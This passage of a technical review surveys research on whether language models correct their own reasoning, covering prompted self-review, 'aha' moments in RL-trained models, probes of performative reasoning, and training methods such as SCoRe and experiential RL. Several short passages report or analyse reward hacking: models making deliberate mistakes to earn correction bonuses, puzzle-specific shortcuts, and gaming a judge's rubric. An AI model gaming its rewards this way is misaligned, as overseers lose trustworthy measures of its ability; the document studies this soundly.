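A model that has learned when to reconsider should turn wrong answers into right ones more often than the reverse. Before the first reasoning models came out, researchers looked for this ability in chatbots and mostly didn't find it.

### Asking a chatbot to check its work

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked a model to answer a question, then to review its answer for problems, then to answer again using the review. The model got no outside feedback. On 200 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

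Earlier studies had reported gains from similar procedures, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The program ended the review as soon as an answer was right, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. The model also did not have to do the hard part, which is judging whether an answer needs changing. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, accuracy fell to 74.7%, because the model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

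Reviewing also takes extra computation, which a model could use in other ways. In one of Huang and colleagues' comparisons, three copies of a chatbot debated one another and reached 83.0% accuracy using nine responses. A majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

GPT-4 also had little to gain from reviewing its answers, since 191 were already right and only 9 were wrong. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found a similar pattern on factual questions of medium difficulty. Prompted reflection helped when most or all of a model's sampled answers were wrong, and often did harm when half or more were right.

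Results for later models are largely similar. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) finds that repeated reflection didn't reliably make GPT-4o more accurate. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports minimal gains for DeepSeek-V3 and suggests that models with reasoning training already correct themselves without being asked. That is plausible, but the gains could also be small because a model with a high score has few errors left to fix.

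All these experiments test models that are asked to review their work. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes this from the corrections that reasoning models appear to make in the middle of a response when they write "wait".

### A million reasoning traces

The largest study of such moments is d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026). They trained two Qwen2.5 models and one Llama 3.1 model with GRPO and tested checkpoints saved every 50 training steps. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, worked on mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles aside to free a car. The two larger models worked only on mathematics. Each checkpoint attempted every test problem eight times at each of four temperatures (settings for how randomly the model picks tokens), which gave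 more than a million traces.

A trace counted as containing a shift if it included a phrase such as "wait" or "scratch that" and the model also changed its plan, for example by switching methods or rejecting an earlier answer. GPT-4o judged whether the plan had changed. On a sample of 20 traces, it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18.

An "aha" moment was a stricter notion, which applied to a problem at a particular checkpoint:

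- at all earlier checkpoints, the model nearly always failed the problem;
- at all earlier checkpoints, it rarely shifted while working on it;
- at this checkpoint, P(correct | shift) − P(correct) exceeds a set threshold, so attempts with a shift succeed more often than attempts in general.

Shifts of any kind occurred in 6.31% of traces, and the detector for "aha" moments flagged 1.79% of samples. Shifts did not become more helpful as training went on.

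For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time, and traces without one were right 16.44% of the time. This comparison is misleading because about 83% of the shifts occurred in Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved, with or without a shift. The results for each task are more useful. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Correct with a shift | Correct without a shift |
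|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.7 | 14.4 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2 | 20.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5 | 28.2 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0 | 28.2 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 5.0 | 20.4 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, traces with a shift did much worse than traces without one in every model. In crosswords they did better, but that result comes from about a thousand traces, and the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for which clues the model was solving.

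The figures for DeepSeek-R1 need some care. The main text gives its shift rate in mathematics as no more than 0.25%, while the paper's tables consistently show about 5%. The prompt also included an unusual instruction to use at most 750 tokens. R1's score of 54% on MATH-500 is low for a reasoning model, so the test probably didn't show how it normally works.

### Attempts already in trouble

These results could arise even if reconsidering does no harm. A model is more likely to reconsider when an attempt has already gone wrong, and such an attempt is likely to fail whatever the model does next.

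Suppose that, halfway through, 80% of attempts are on track and 20% are not. Attempts on track succeed 90% of the time. Those off track succeed 10% of the time if the model carries on and 30% if it reconsiders. The model reconsiders in half of the off-track attempts and in none of the others. Attempts in which it reconsiders then succeed 30% of the time, while the rest succeed 81% of the time. Reconsidering tripled the chance of success in the attempts where it occurred, but comparing the two groups makes it look harmful.

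In mathematics, the gap for the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 18.4 percentage points overall, but it shrank to 8.3 when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem. More than half of the gap therefore arose because the model shifts more often on problems it tends to get wrong. The rest could still reflect differences between attempts, since one may contain an early slip that another avoids.

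*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) measured how the chance of success changed over the course of failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at AIME problems. The researchers cut each attempt at ten evenly spaced points and let the model continue 16 times from each point. In the examples they present, the model often succeeded from the early points, but its success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. After such a drop, an attempt will usually fail even if a shift improves its odds.

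Other correlations have the same weakness. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found that wrong answers from two small reasoning models contained more words such as "wait" than right ones did, and warns that too much reflection traps a model in fruitless exploration. A model that can't find the answer will also keep looking for it. In *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), at least 93% of long AIME traces backtracked, whether their final answers were right or wrong. The right ones typically did so earlier, and the wrong ones were still revising near the end. This is what we would expect if models stop revising once they have a good answer. (The contrast between 93% and 6% also shows how far the frequency of reflection depends on its definition and on how much room the model has.)

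Despite the selection problem, the shifts that the detector found can't explain much of the improvement from training in mathematics. The 1.5-billion-parameter model shifted in 2.65% of its traces and got 14.4% of those right, so correct traces with a shift made up only 0.4% of the total. Even if the shift caused every one of those successes, it would have added only 0.4 points of accuracy, compared with the four points that the model gained from training.

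### Making the model reconsider

An experiment can avoid the selection problem by triggering reconsideration in every attempt, instead of waiting for the model to reconsider on its own. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro recorded each model's first response, then queried the model again with the same settings and an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." The smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%.

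The published counts also allow us to work out what happened to right and wrong answers separately.

| Model, mathematics | First pass | Second pass | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 17% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 37% | 22% |

The smallest model lost right answers at the same rate as it fixed wrong ones. Its score rose because it had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was more discriminating, while Llama lost so many right answers that reconsidering lowered its score. (The researchers tested these two models on only part of the data, because of the cost.)

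In the smallest model, the second pass produced 50,574 fixes and 23,500 losses. A fresh attempt of the same quality would produce about as many losses as fixes, so the gain is not just luck. But the experiment had no second pass without the cue, so it can't separate the effect of the instruction to reconsider from the effect of a second chance to use 750 tokens. It also had no comparison with a majority vote.

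It also doesn't establish that the model's own shifts help, because the cue came from outside, as in Essential AI's test. Noticing an error may be the main difficulty. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four open instruction-following models and found that inserted expressions of doubt steered them away from mistaken paths, but the models were poor at detecting their own errors as they wrote. They also had trouble fixing errors, solving fewer than 40% of the problems even when they had the error's location.

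*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that reflection can save a great deal of computation if it locates early mistakes, because the model can return to the point where it went wrong. If reflection can't locate them, it has no fundamental advantage over separate attempts on long problems. When the researchers had models reflect repeatedly on AIME problems, success rates sometimes jumped and sometimes stayed the same or fell.

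These GRPO-trained models are a weak test of what reinforcement learning does at the scale of R1, because they were all small and their training runs were short. Training raised their mathematics scores by only four to eight points, and they were already prompted to repeat their steps if they spotted an error.

### The first answer and what follows it

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined stronger models. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, which ranged from 7 to 685 billion parameters and included a version of DeepSeek-R1. Another language model marked every point in the reasoning where the reasoning model had reached a possible answer. People who checked 426 of these marks agreed with 94% of them.

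The researchers defined reflection as the text between one possible answer and the next. If the correct answer is 408, a reflection is corrective when the model's answer changes from 398 to 408, and confirmatory when the answer stays the same, whether right or wrong. More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and in most models fewer than 2% were corrective. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

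The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is. Most first answers are right, especially on easier problems, so there is nothing to correct. A model that confirms a right answer five times also adds five reflections to the count. The number of errors that reflection removes is a more informative measure.

When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9% and it used 30% fewer tokens. Continuing past the first answer therefore removed a net 3.8 of 19.1 percentage points of error, or about a fifth. On MATH-500 it removed 3.0 of 5.6 points, more than half. These shares are probably somewhat too high, because part of the drop may come from mistakes by the small model that decided when an answer had appeared. They still suggest that reflection after the first answer fixes a useful minority of errors but uses considerably more tokens.

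Kang and colleagues also tested whether models could learn to correct errors by imitation. They found about 6,000 problems that Qwen3-8B had solved correctly in two ways, once after fixing a wrong answer along the way and once while only confirming a right answer. They then fine-tuned two models on five mixtures of these solutions. "Correction rate" in the table is the chance that a wrong answer is followed by a right one. All figures are percentages.

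| Examples that fix an error | Llama 3.1-8B correction rate | Llama 3.1-8B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B correction rate | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 26.9 | 4.1 | 44.1 |
| 25 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 4.6 | 44.8 |
| 50 | 5.8 | 27.3 | 4.5 | 43.1 |
| 75 | 5.0 | 25.6 | 4.3 | 44.4 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 26.6 | 3.6 | 44.1 |

More corrective examples made no consistent difference. Models given no corrective examples fixed their errors about as often as models given only corrective examples. This result applies to learning by imitation, and rewarding a model for fixing its own errors might work differently.

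The same team compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of the first answer rose by 7.7 points, and the contribution of later reflection rose by 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. Both models had learned to write long reasoning traces before this training, so it may have had little room to improve their reflection. Reinforcement learning did produce useful retries in the multiplication experiment, which started from an ordinary chat model.

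The definition of reflection limits what these comparisons can show. If a model corrects a mistake before reaching any answer, Kang and colleagues count the correction as part of the first try. Some of the 7.7 points could therefore come from better checking before the first answer. *FoE* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It found that reflection removes few errors overall, but models of nearly all sizes reflect more often, more completely and in more depth in their first solution than in later ones. In later solutions, they often announce a correction and then continue with the same faulty logic.

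*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) classed successful corrections anywhere in a trace as reactive if they followed a contradiction or failed check, and as proactive if the model re-examined an earlier step before any error had come to light. Proactive corrections were largely absent in ordinary models but appeared consistently in four reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The count included only traces that ended in a right answer, so it doesn't measure how often such corrections fail. At least two of the four models had learned to reason by imitating R1's output, so reinforcement learning was at most an indirect cause in those models.

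### Does the text match what happens inside the model?

A model might write "wait" out of habit after it has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose. If a probe can predict the choice correctly early in the trace, the model has in effect already settled on it, whatever it goes on to write.

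On MMLU, which mostly tests factual recall, the probes could often predict the final answer from the start. In one history question, R1 wrote that it needed to recall a term and went through all the options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed high. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the probes became accurate only gradually as the model worked, which suggests that the written reasoning contributed to the answer.

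Reconsideration was less performative than the rest of the text. The team sorted R1's MMLU responses by whether the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracks made up 2.0% of steps in the responses where it did and 4.5% in the others. The abstract's claim that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts is too strong for a difference of about two to one.

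The comparison is also partly circular, because a response automatically moves to the less confident group if a reconsideration lowers the probe's confidence below 90%. A better test is whether the words and the internal changes occur at about the same time, and the results were mixed. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the words tended to come before the jump. The patterns also changed with the size of the window.

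So models tend to reconsider when they are uncertain, which fits the finding that "wait" is more common after a planted error than after a correct step. But the probe predicts the model's final choice, whether or not it is correct, and a model can switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

Models can also correct errors without writing that they have done so. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in partly written solutions to school arithmetic problems. Models in the R1 family explicitly corrected fewer than 6% of them, yet in 55% to 78% of cases they left the error in the text and still gave the right final answer. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, explicitly recovered from 82% of the errors planted in MATH-500 solutions. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), models often kept checking their work when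 the researchers banned words such as "wait", and a 7-billion-parameter model did so more reliably than a smaller one.

Some reflection seems unnecessary. *Reflection Steering* (2026) weakened the internal activity associated with reflection while the model was running, which cut reasoning tokens by an average of 16.9%. Accuracy held up best in mathematics.

### Stronger models and feedback from outside

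*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that older, weaker chat models fixed 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their mistakes as a stronger DeepSeek model did. Its proposed explanation is that a strong model has already avoided the easy mistakes, so those that remain are harder to fix. A low correction rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean poor judgement.

The clearest recent evidence of useful correction in large models comes from agents. *When to Intervene?* (2026) tracked models operating a computer and found that they recovered without help from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%), usually within a few steps. On web tasks they recovered from 32.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's recovery rate was 20.6 percentage points higher than the older Claude 3.7's on the same tasks.

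Unlike Huang and colleagues' chatbots, these agents get outside feedback, because the screen shows what each action did, but they can still fail to recover fully from an error. *SecondChance* (2026) tests agents on tasks where an error has already occurred. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of runs without help and 27% with a repair plan. Models often fixed the error without completing the recovery. On one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that reached the goal left the original error in place, so reaching the goal doesn't prove that an agent corrected its error.

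Whether reflection corrects errors depends on the model. In large reasoning models working on mathematics, reflection after the first answer adds a few points of accuracy, though most of it changes nothing. Reflection does not correct errors when chatbots review their answers without feedback. After brief GRPO training, small models spontaneously change plans too rarely to explain their gains from training, and nobody has shown whether these changes help. Strong agents recover from many of their errors, but comparing successive commercial models can't show how much of this ability comes from reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in many other ways.

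## Can reflection be trained directly?

Training on verifiable rewards usually scores only the final answer, so a model learns to check its work only as far as checking raises that score. Some developers have designed methods that target reflection directly. These methods differ in what the model sees, what earns a reward and what changes in the weights, and an early, influential one leaves the weights unchanged.

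### Lessons kept in the prompt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gave an agent a written memory of its failures. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator decides whether it has failed. The evaluator can be a simple rule, a set of tests or another prompt to a language model. After a failure, the model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short account of what went wrong. It then starts the task again with that account in its prompt. The memory usually holds only one to three of these accounts.

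One task in AlfWorld, a text game set in a household, was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent picked up a mug from desk 1, went to another desk to find a lamp, and failed. It then wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first, and that there was one on desk 1. Its next attempt succeeded. Much of this lesson is the lamp's location, which helps the agent repeat the task but would be useless in another house.

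With such notes, the agent completed 130 of 134 AlfWorld tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. An agent that retried without notes stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round. Reflexion solved 91% of the short programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

The notes depend on good feedback. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60%. It solved 68% when it wrote its own tests, ran them and reflected on the failures. With reflection but no tests it solved 52%, because it couldn't tell which programs were already right, so it damaged some of them. With tests but no written reflection it stayed at 60%. Each change from 60% is only four problems, but the harm from reflecting without feedback matches what Huang and colleagues found in chatbots.

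The tests a model writes for itself can also miss errors. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, about 16% of the Python programs that passed these tests were wrong, and Reflexion scored slightly below GPT-4 alone. On a simulated shopping site, the agent wrote unhelpful reflections, and the researchers stopped after four rounds without improvement.

### Why imitating corrections fails

Developers have to change a model's weights to make a correction habit last, and the obvious way is to fine-tune it on examples of corrected mistakes. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They gave the model a mathematics problem, told it that its answer might contain an error, and had it answer again. They used the same instruction whether or not the first answer was right.

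The table shows the results on 500 MATH problems, as percentages of all problems. SCoRe is the team's own method, which uses reinforcement learning.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
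| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Successful corrections always change the first answer, so a model that imitates them learns to change its answer but not when to do so. Training on them made the model change even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding examples in which a right answer stays the same had the opposite effect, and in one case the model never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one.

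The researchers identify two causes. One is distribution shift, a mismatch between the mistakes in the examples and the mistakes the trained model makes. As fine-tuning went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model, but worse at correcting its own. The other is what they call behavior collapse, in which the model puts its effort into the first answer and then repeats it with few or no edits. (Kang and colleagues' later experiment, in which more corrective examples made no consistent difference, fits this picture.)

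Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts removes the mismatch but doesn't prevent the collapse. When the team rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved, but the gap between them didn't grow. A model can earn full reward on the training problems either by correcting a wrong first answer or by getting the answer right at first and repeating it, and the second strategy was easier to learn.

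### A bonus for improving on the first try

SCoRe blocks the easy strategy in two stages. In stage one, training rewards only the second answer, and a strong KL penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The model can therefore increase its reward only by improving its second answer.

Stage two rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α (r₂ − r₁),

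where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, correcting a wrong answer earns 1 + 2 = 3 on the second attempt, repeating a right answer earns 1, and spoiling a right answer earns −2.

This bonus can unintentionally favor a wrong first answer. The total reward over both attempts is (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂, so with α = 2 a wrong answer followed by a right one gets 3, while two right answers get 2. If training credits the first attempt with the total, a model could increase its reward by making a mistake on purpose. There is no sign that this happened in mathematics, where accuracy on the first attempt rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

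Before SCoRe training, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points from its first answer to its second, but after training it rose by 4.4. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, the share of which fell by 14.4 points, while the share of problems that went from wrong to right rose by only 1.2. In programming, the model also learned to correct more wrong answers. With Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, the share of problems it corrected almost doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the gain from a second answer rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points.

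Both parts of the recipe contributed to the 4.4-point gain on MATH, which fell to 2.6 points without the bonus and to 2.2 without stage one. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers produced the most accurate first answers (61.8%), but the second answers were 2.4 points less accurate. Rewarding single answers therefore didn't teach this older chat model to revise when asked.

Correcting answers was also a better use of compute than generating more independent ones. With 32 responses per problem, a majority vote among independent answers added 7.4 points, while 16 answers followed by 16 corrections added 10.5. The team trained only one round of correction, so later rounds might help less.

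### Reflection as a step in training

SCoRe's model still needs a second attempt when someone uses it. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, use reflection during training and then remove it. Each pass through their method has six steps:

1. The model sees the task alone and makes an attempt.
2. The environment returns a reward and a text message, such as "The agent fell into the hole".
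3. If the attempt earned less than full reward, the model reads the task, the attempt and the feedback, along with a stored reflection that worked earlier, and writes a reflection on what to change.
4. The model makes a second attempt. It sees the task and the reflection.
5. The second attempt earns its own reward, and the reflection earns the same amount. A policy-gradient update then adjusts the weights for both attempts and the reflection.
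6. If the second attempt earned a reward, fine-tuning trains the model to produce it from the task alone, without the reflection.

The last step absorbs the correction into the policy, so the finished model needs neither feedback nor a second attempt.

The researchers compared this with ordinary GRPO on verifiable rewards. They gave the baseline ten attempts per task and their own method about half as many first attempts, to keep computation similar. In FrozenLake the model crosses a grid with holes, and in Sokoban it pushes a box onto a target. The model wasn't given the rules of either game, and letters with no obvious meaning stood for the objects. HotpotQA questions require several searches of Wikipedia. The table gives the average test reward, out of a maximum of 1.

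| Model and task | GRPO | Full method | Without stored reflections | Without written reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

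The paper's headline gains of "up to +81%" and "+11%" are differences in reward, from 0.06 to 0.87 in Sokoban and from 0.45 to 0.56 in HotpotQA. The Sokoban gain is large partly because GRPO barely learned the game. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, but a retry informed by feedback can produce a first success. The puzzles were also small, with one box and a solution of at most eight moves.

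The last column shows results without the written reflection. The model still got a second attempt, but instead of a reflection it saw the record of its first attempt and a general instruction to improve. For Qwen in Sokoban, this was enough to raise the reward from 0.06 to 0.59, about two thirds of the full gain. In FrozenLake, this version did worse than GRPO, so the second attempt improved on GRPO only when the model wrote a reflection. Storing reflections for later tasks helped much less, and in one case the model did better without storing them, perhaps because early reflections were wrong.

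In early experiments, Shi and colleagues also had the model reflect on successful attempts. The model sometimes responded with shortcuts that solved only the current puzzle, which earned full reward on the retry but taught it nothing general. The researchers called this reward hacking and restricted reflection to failed attempts.

All these scores come from a single attempt without a reflection step. They show that reflecting during training can make a model better at a task, but they don't measure whether the finished model is better at noticing its own mistakes.

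### Rewarding correct verdicts

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward a model for noticing mistakes. The model first answers mathematics problems, and a fixed check labels each answer right or wrong. The model then sees a problem with one of its own answers and must judge whether the answer is correct. It earns a reward only if its judgement matches the label, and none for solving the problem. GRPO then makes successful judgements more likely.

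If most of a model's answers are wrong, it could exploit this reward by always writing "incorrect". The researchers prevent this by putting equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each batch, so giving the same verdict every time is right only half the time.

They compared this training with ordinary training on solving problems, using three Qwen2.5 models and six sets of mathematics problems. The table shows how well the models solved problems after training.

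| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to verify | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

On average, learning to judge answers worked about as well as learning to produce them, and the largest model needed only a quarter of the tokens. A likely reason is that judging an answer often requires working out the problem, so the training includes practice at solving. Some individual scores differed more. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.1% after training to solve and 11.7% after training to verify. The comparison leaves out the models' scores before training, so it doesn't show how much either method improved them.

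Chen and colleagues argue that training models to verify solutions makes them better at solving problems, but not the reverse. Their results support this for the two smaller models. But when the 7-billion-parameter model judged another model's solutions, training it to solve problems raised its accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as much as training it to verify, which raised it to 69.5%.

For a more direct test of reflection, GPT-4.1 planted mistakes in partly written solutions to 1,545 problems, and models continued from the flawed text. The model trained to verify answers recovered from the mistakes much more often than the original model, while the model trained to solve problems did so only slightly more often. This suggests that practice at judging finished answers also helps a model catch errors partway through a solution.

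Alternating the two kinds of training gave the best average for the 7-billion-parameter model, 40.3%. Mixing both rewards into every step gave 37.2%, lower than either kind of training alone.

### Rewards from a judge

A right-or-wrong label doesn't measure how good a reflection was, so in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had another language model, such as GPT-4o, grade the reflections. Before this stage, they had each model criticize its own solutions, kept the critiques that reached the correct answer, and fine-tuned the model to write similar ones.

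In the reinforcement learning that followed, the judge read the model's whole reasoning trace and scored its reflection from 0 to 10. A reflection that misjudged whether a step was correct could score no more than 2. Finding and fixing an error earned 6 to 8, and checking an answer by a different method could earn 9 or 10. GRPO then favored the traces with higher scores.

For a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, average accuracy on four tests rose from 58.5% to 61.7% after the imitation stage and to 65.1% after reinforcement learning. Some of the last gain would probably have come from ordinary rewards for correct answers. A comparison with a smaller model addresses this. On AIME 2024, training with only the judge's score or only the outcome reward leveled off at 42–44%, while the combination peaked near 49%. (The paper's formula contains only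 the judge's score, although the text describes a combination, so it is unclear how much each part counted.)

The team also found that the share of reflective words appearing in correct responses rose from 0.38 to 0.54. This is weak evidence of better reflection, because the share rises with accuracy even if the model reflects exactly as before.

In another test, the 7-billion-parameter model criticized and revised a different model's AIME 2024 answers, 23.3% of which were right. Before training, its revisions lowered the score to 20.0%. After both stages of training, they raised it to 50.0%. The trained model scored 63.1% when it solved the same problems from scratch, so reading the other model's answers still seemed to lower its score.

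The obvious danger is that a model learns to game the judge's score. This rubric rewards visible corrections, so a model could make an easy mistake just to correct it, or add checks it doesn't need. DeepSeek's model had exploited its helpfulness reward in a similar way. Accuracy rose in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so their models learned more than how to score well with GPT-4o. But those experiments used mathematics and science questions with known answers. A judge would be most useful on questions without known answers, where nobody could measure accuracy this way.

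### Learning from explanations without a reward

The methods so far that change a model's weights all use rewards. *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes one that doesn't. The agent, Qwen3.5-4B, tries to fix a bug in a software project. It then reads a summary of what it did, its final code and any test results, and writes four short explanations. Each identifies an important assumption or decision, the evidence for or against it, and when the lesson applies.

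Fine-tuning then trains the model to predict these explanations. It doesn't train the model to repeat its actions, and it treats explanations of successes and failures alike. Later attempts have no explanation in the prompt, so any improvement must come from the changed weights.

The researchers compared several methods on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks.

| Training | Tasks solved |
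|---|---|
| None | 44.2% |
| Experiential reinforcement learning | 45.6% |
| Imitating a stronger model's critiques | 46.0% |
| Imitating its own successful revisions | 46.8% |
| Imitating its own attempts, right or wrong | 47.0% |
| GRPO | 48.0% |
| Imitating its own explanations | 49.2% |

The lead over GRPO is only six tasks, but training with explanations took much less time. The model reached 49.0% after 1.29 hours, while GRPO took 8.30 hours to reach 48.0%. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the scores were 58.8% with explanations and 55.8% with GRPO. Light and colleagues adapted experiential reinforcement learning to programming themselves, so its low score isn't strong evidence against the original method.

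The explanations don't account for the whole 5.0-point gain. Training the model on its own attempts, including the failures, produced 2.8 points without any reflection. But the content of the explanations affected what the model learned. When the model was prompted to explain how it could have solved a task more directly, its later attempts used 11.7% fewer tokens, although the training didn't penalize length.

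With this method, a model can also learn from tasks on which its every attempt fails. Light and colleagues trained separate models on single tasks that the original model had failed in all 64 attempts, and success rates reached 1.75% on one task and 3.29% on another. The original model may already have been able to solve these tasks occasionally, since a model that succeeds 1.75% of the time would still fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time. The improvement was clearer on a third task, where success rose from 2 in 64 attempts (about 3%) to 12%.

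### Whether reward is needed

These results show that a capable agent can improve without a reward in its training objective. Even the verdict was unnecessary, since the model also reached 49.2% when its explanations were based on a record that left out the final test results. It still had information about success, however, because the record included the tests the agent had run during its attempt. The researchers had also used test results to choose training tasks that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. (They did this to help GRPO, which needs such tasks.)

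The model could already solve 44.2% of the tasks and explain its work, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations could replace reinforcement learning from the start. Progress also leveled off after about 20 updates, as the explanations became repetitive. GRPO's training reward kept rising for longer, while its score on new tasks fell from 48.0% to 46.0%.

The methods also place their costs in different parts of a model's life.

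| Method | Source of the training signal | Extra work in training | Extra work in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | None | None | Notes and repeated attempts |
| SCoRe | A fixed check of both answers | Two answers per problem, in two stages | A second answer |
| Experiential reinforcement learning | Reward from the environment | A reflection and retry after each failure | None |
| Self-verification | A fixed check of the verdict | Answers for the model to judge | None |
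| Judged reflection | Another model's score | A judge for every trace | None |
| Retrospection without reward | The model's own explanations | Four explanations per attempt | None |

Training an agent on explanations of its failures doesn't require a fixed check, so the agent could learn from ordinary work. Without a check, though, it could also learn a plausible but false account of why it failed. Light and colleagues acknowledge this risk but didn't filter explanations for accuracy.

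In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine these approaches. They collected 24,510 real error messages from software tools and inserted similar errors into an agent's training environments. They extracted 1,170 rules for recovering from mistakes by comparing successful and failed attempts from nine models. They then returned the environment to the point just before a mistake, gave the agent the relevant rule as a hint, and kept the continuation only if it completed the task. Fine-tuning used the successful continuations with the hints deleted.

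Many of the mistakes came from other models, which risks the mismatch that Kumar and colleagues described. A final stage of reinforcement learning uses the agent's own attempts, some made with faulty tools. A verifier rewards success. A second signal compares how likely each of the agent's words is with and without the rule in the prompt, which shows where the rule would have changed its decisions. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way averaged 58.6 on five tests of tool use, higher than the other training methods in the comparison.

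## How did reinforcement learning turn reasoning models into agents?

DeepSeek-R1 could reason for thousands of tokens, but it couldn't run a program or look anything up, so it could check a step only by reasoning further. An agent can run code and use the result to choose its next step. Developers train agents with much the same loop of attempts, scores and weight updates that they use for reasoning models, though acting in an environment complicates each part.

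### What the agent can't see

Suppose an online shop lists its products across several pages. A function calculates how many pages it needs by dividing the number of products by the number per page and rounding down. With 10 products at 3 per page, it returns 3, so the tenth product never appears. Somebody asks a model to fix this.

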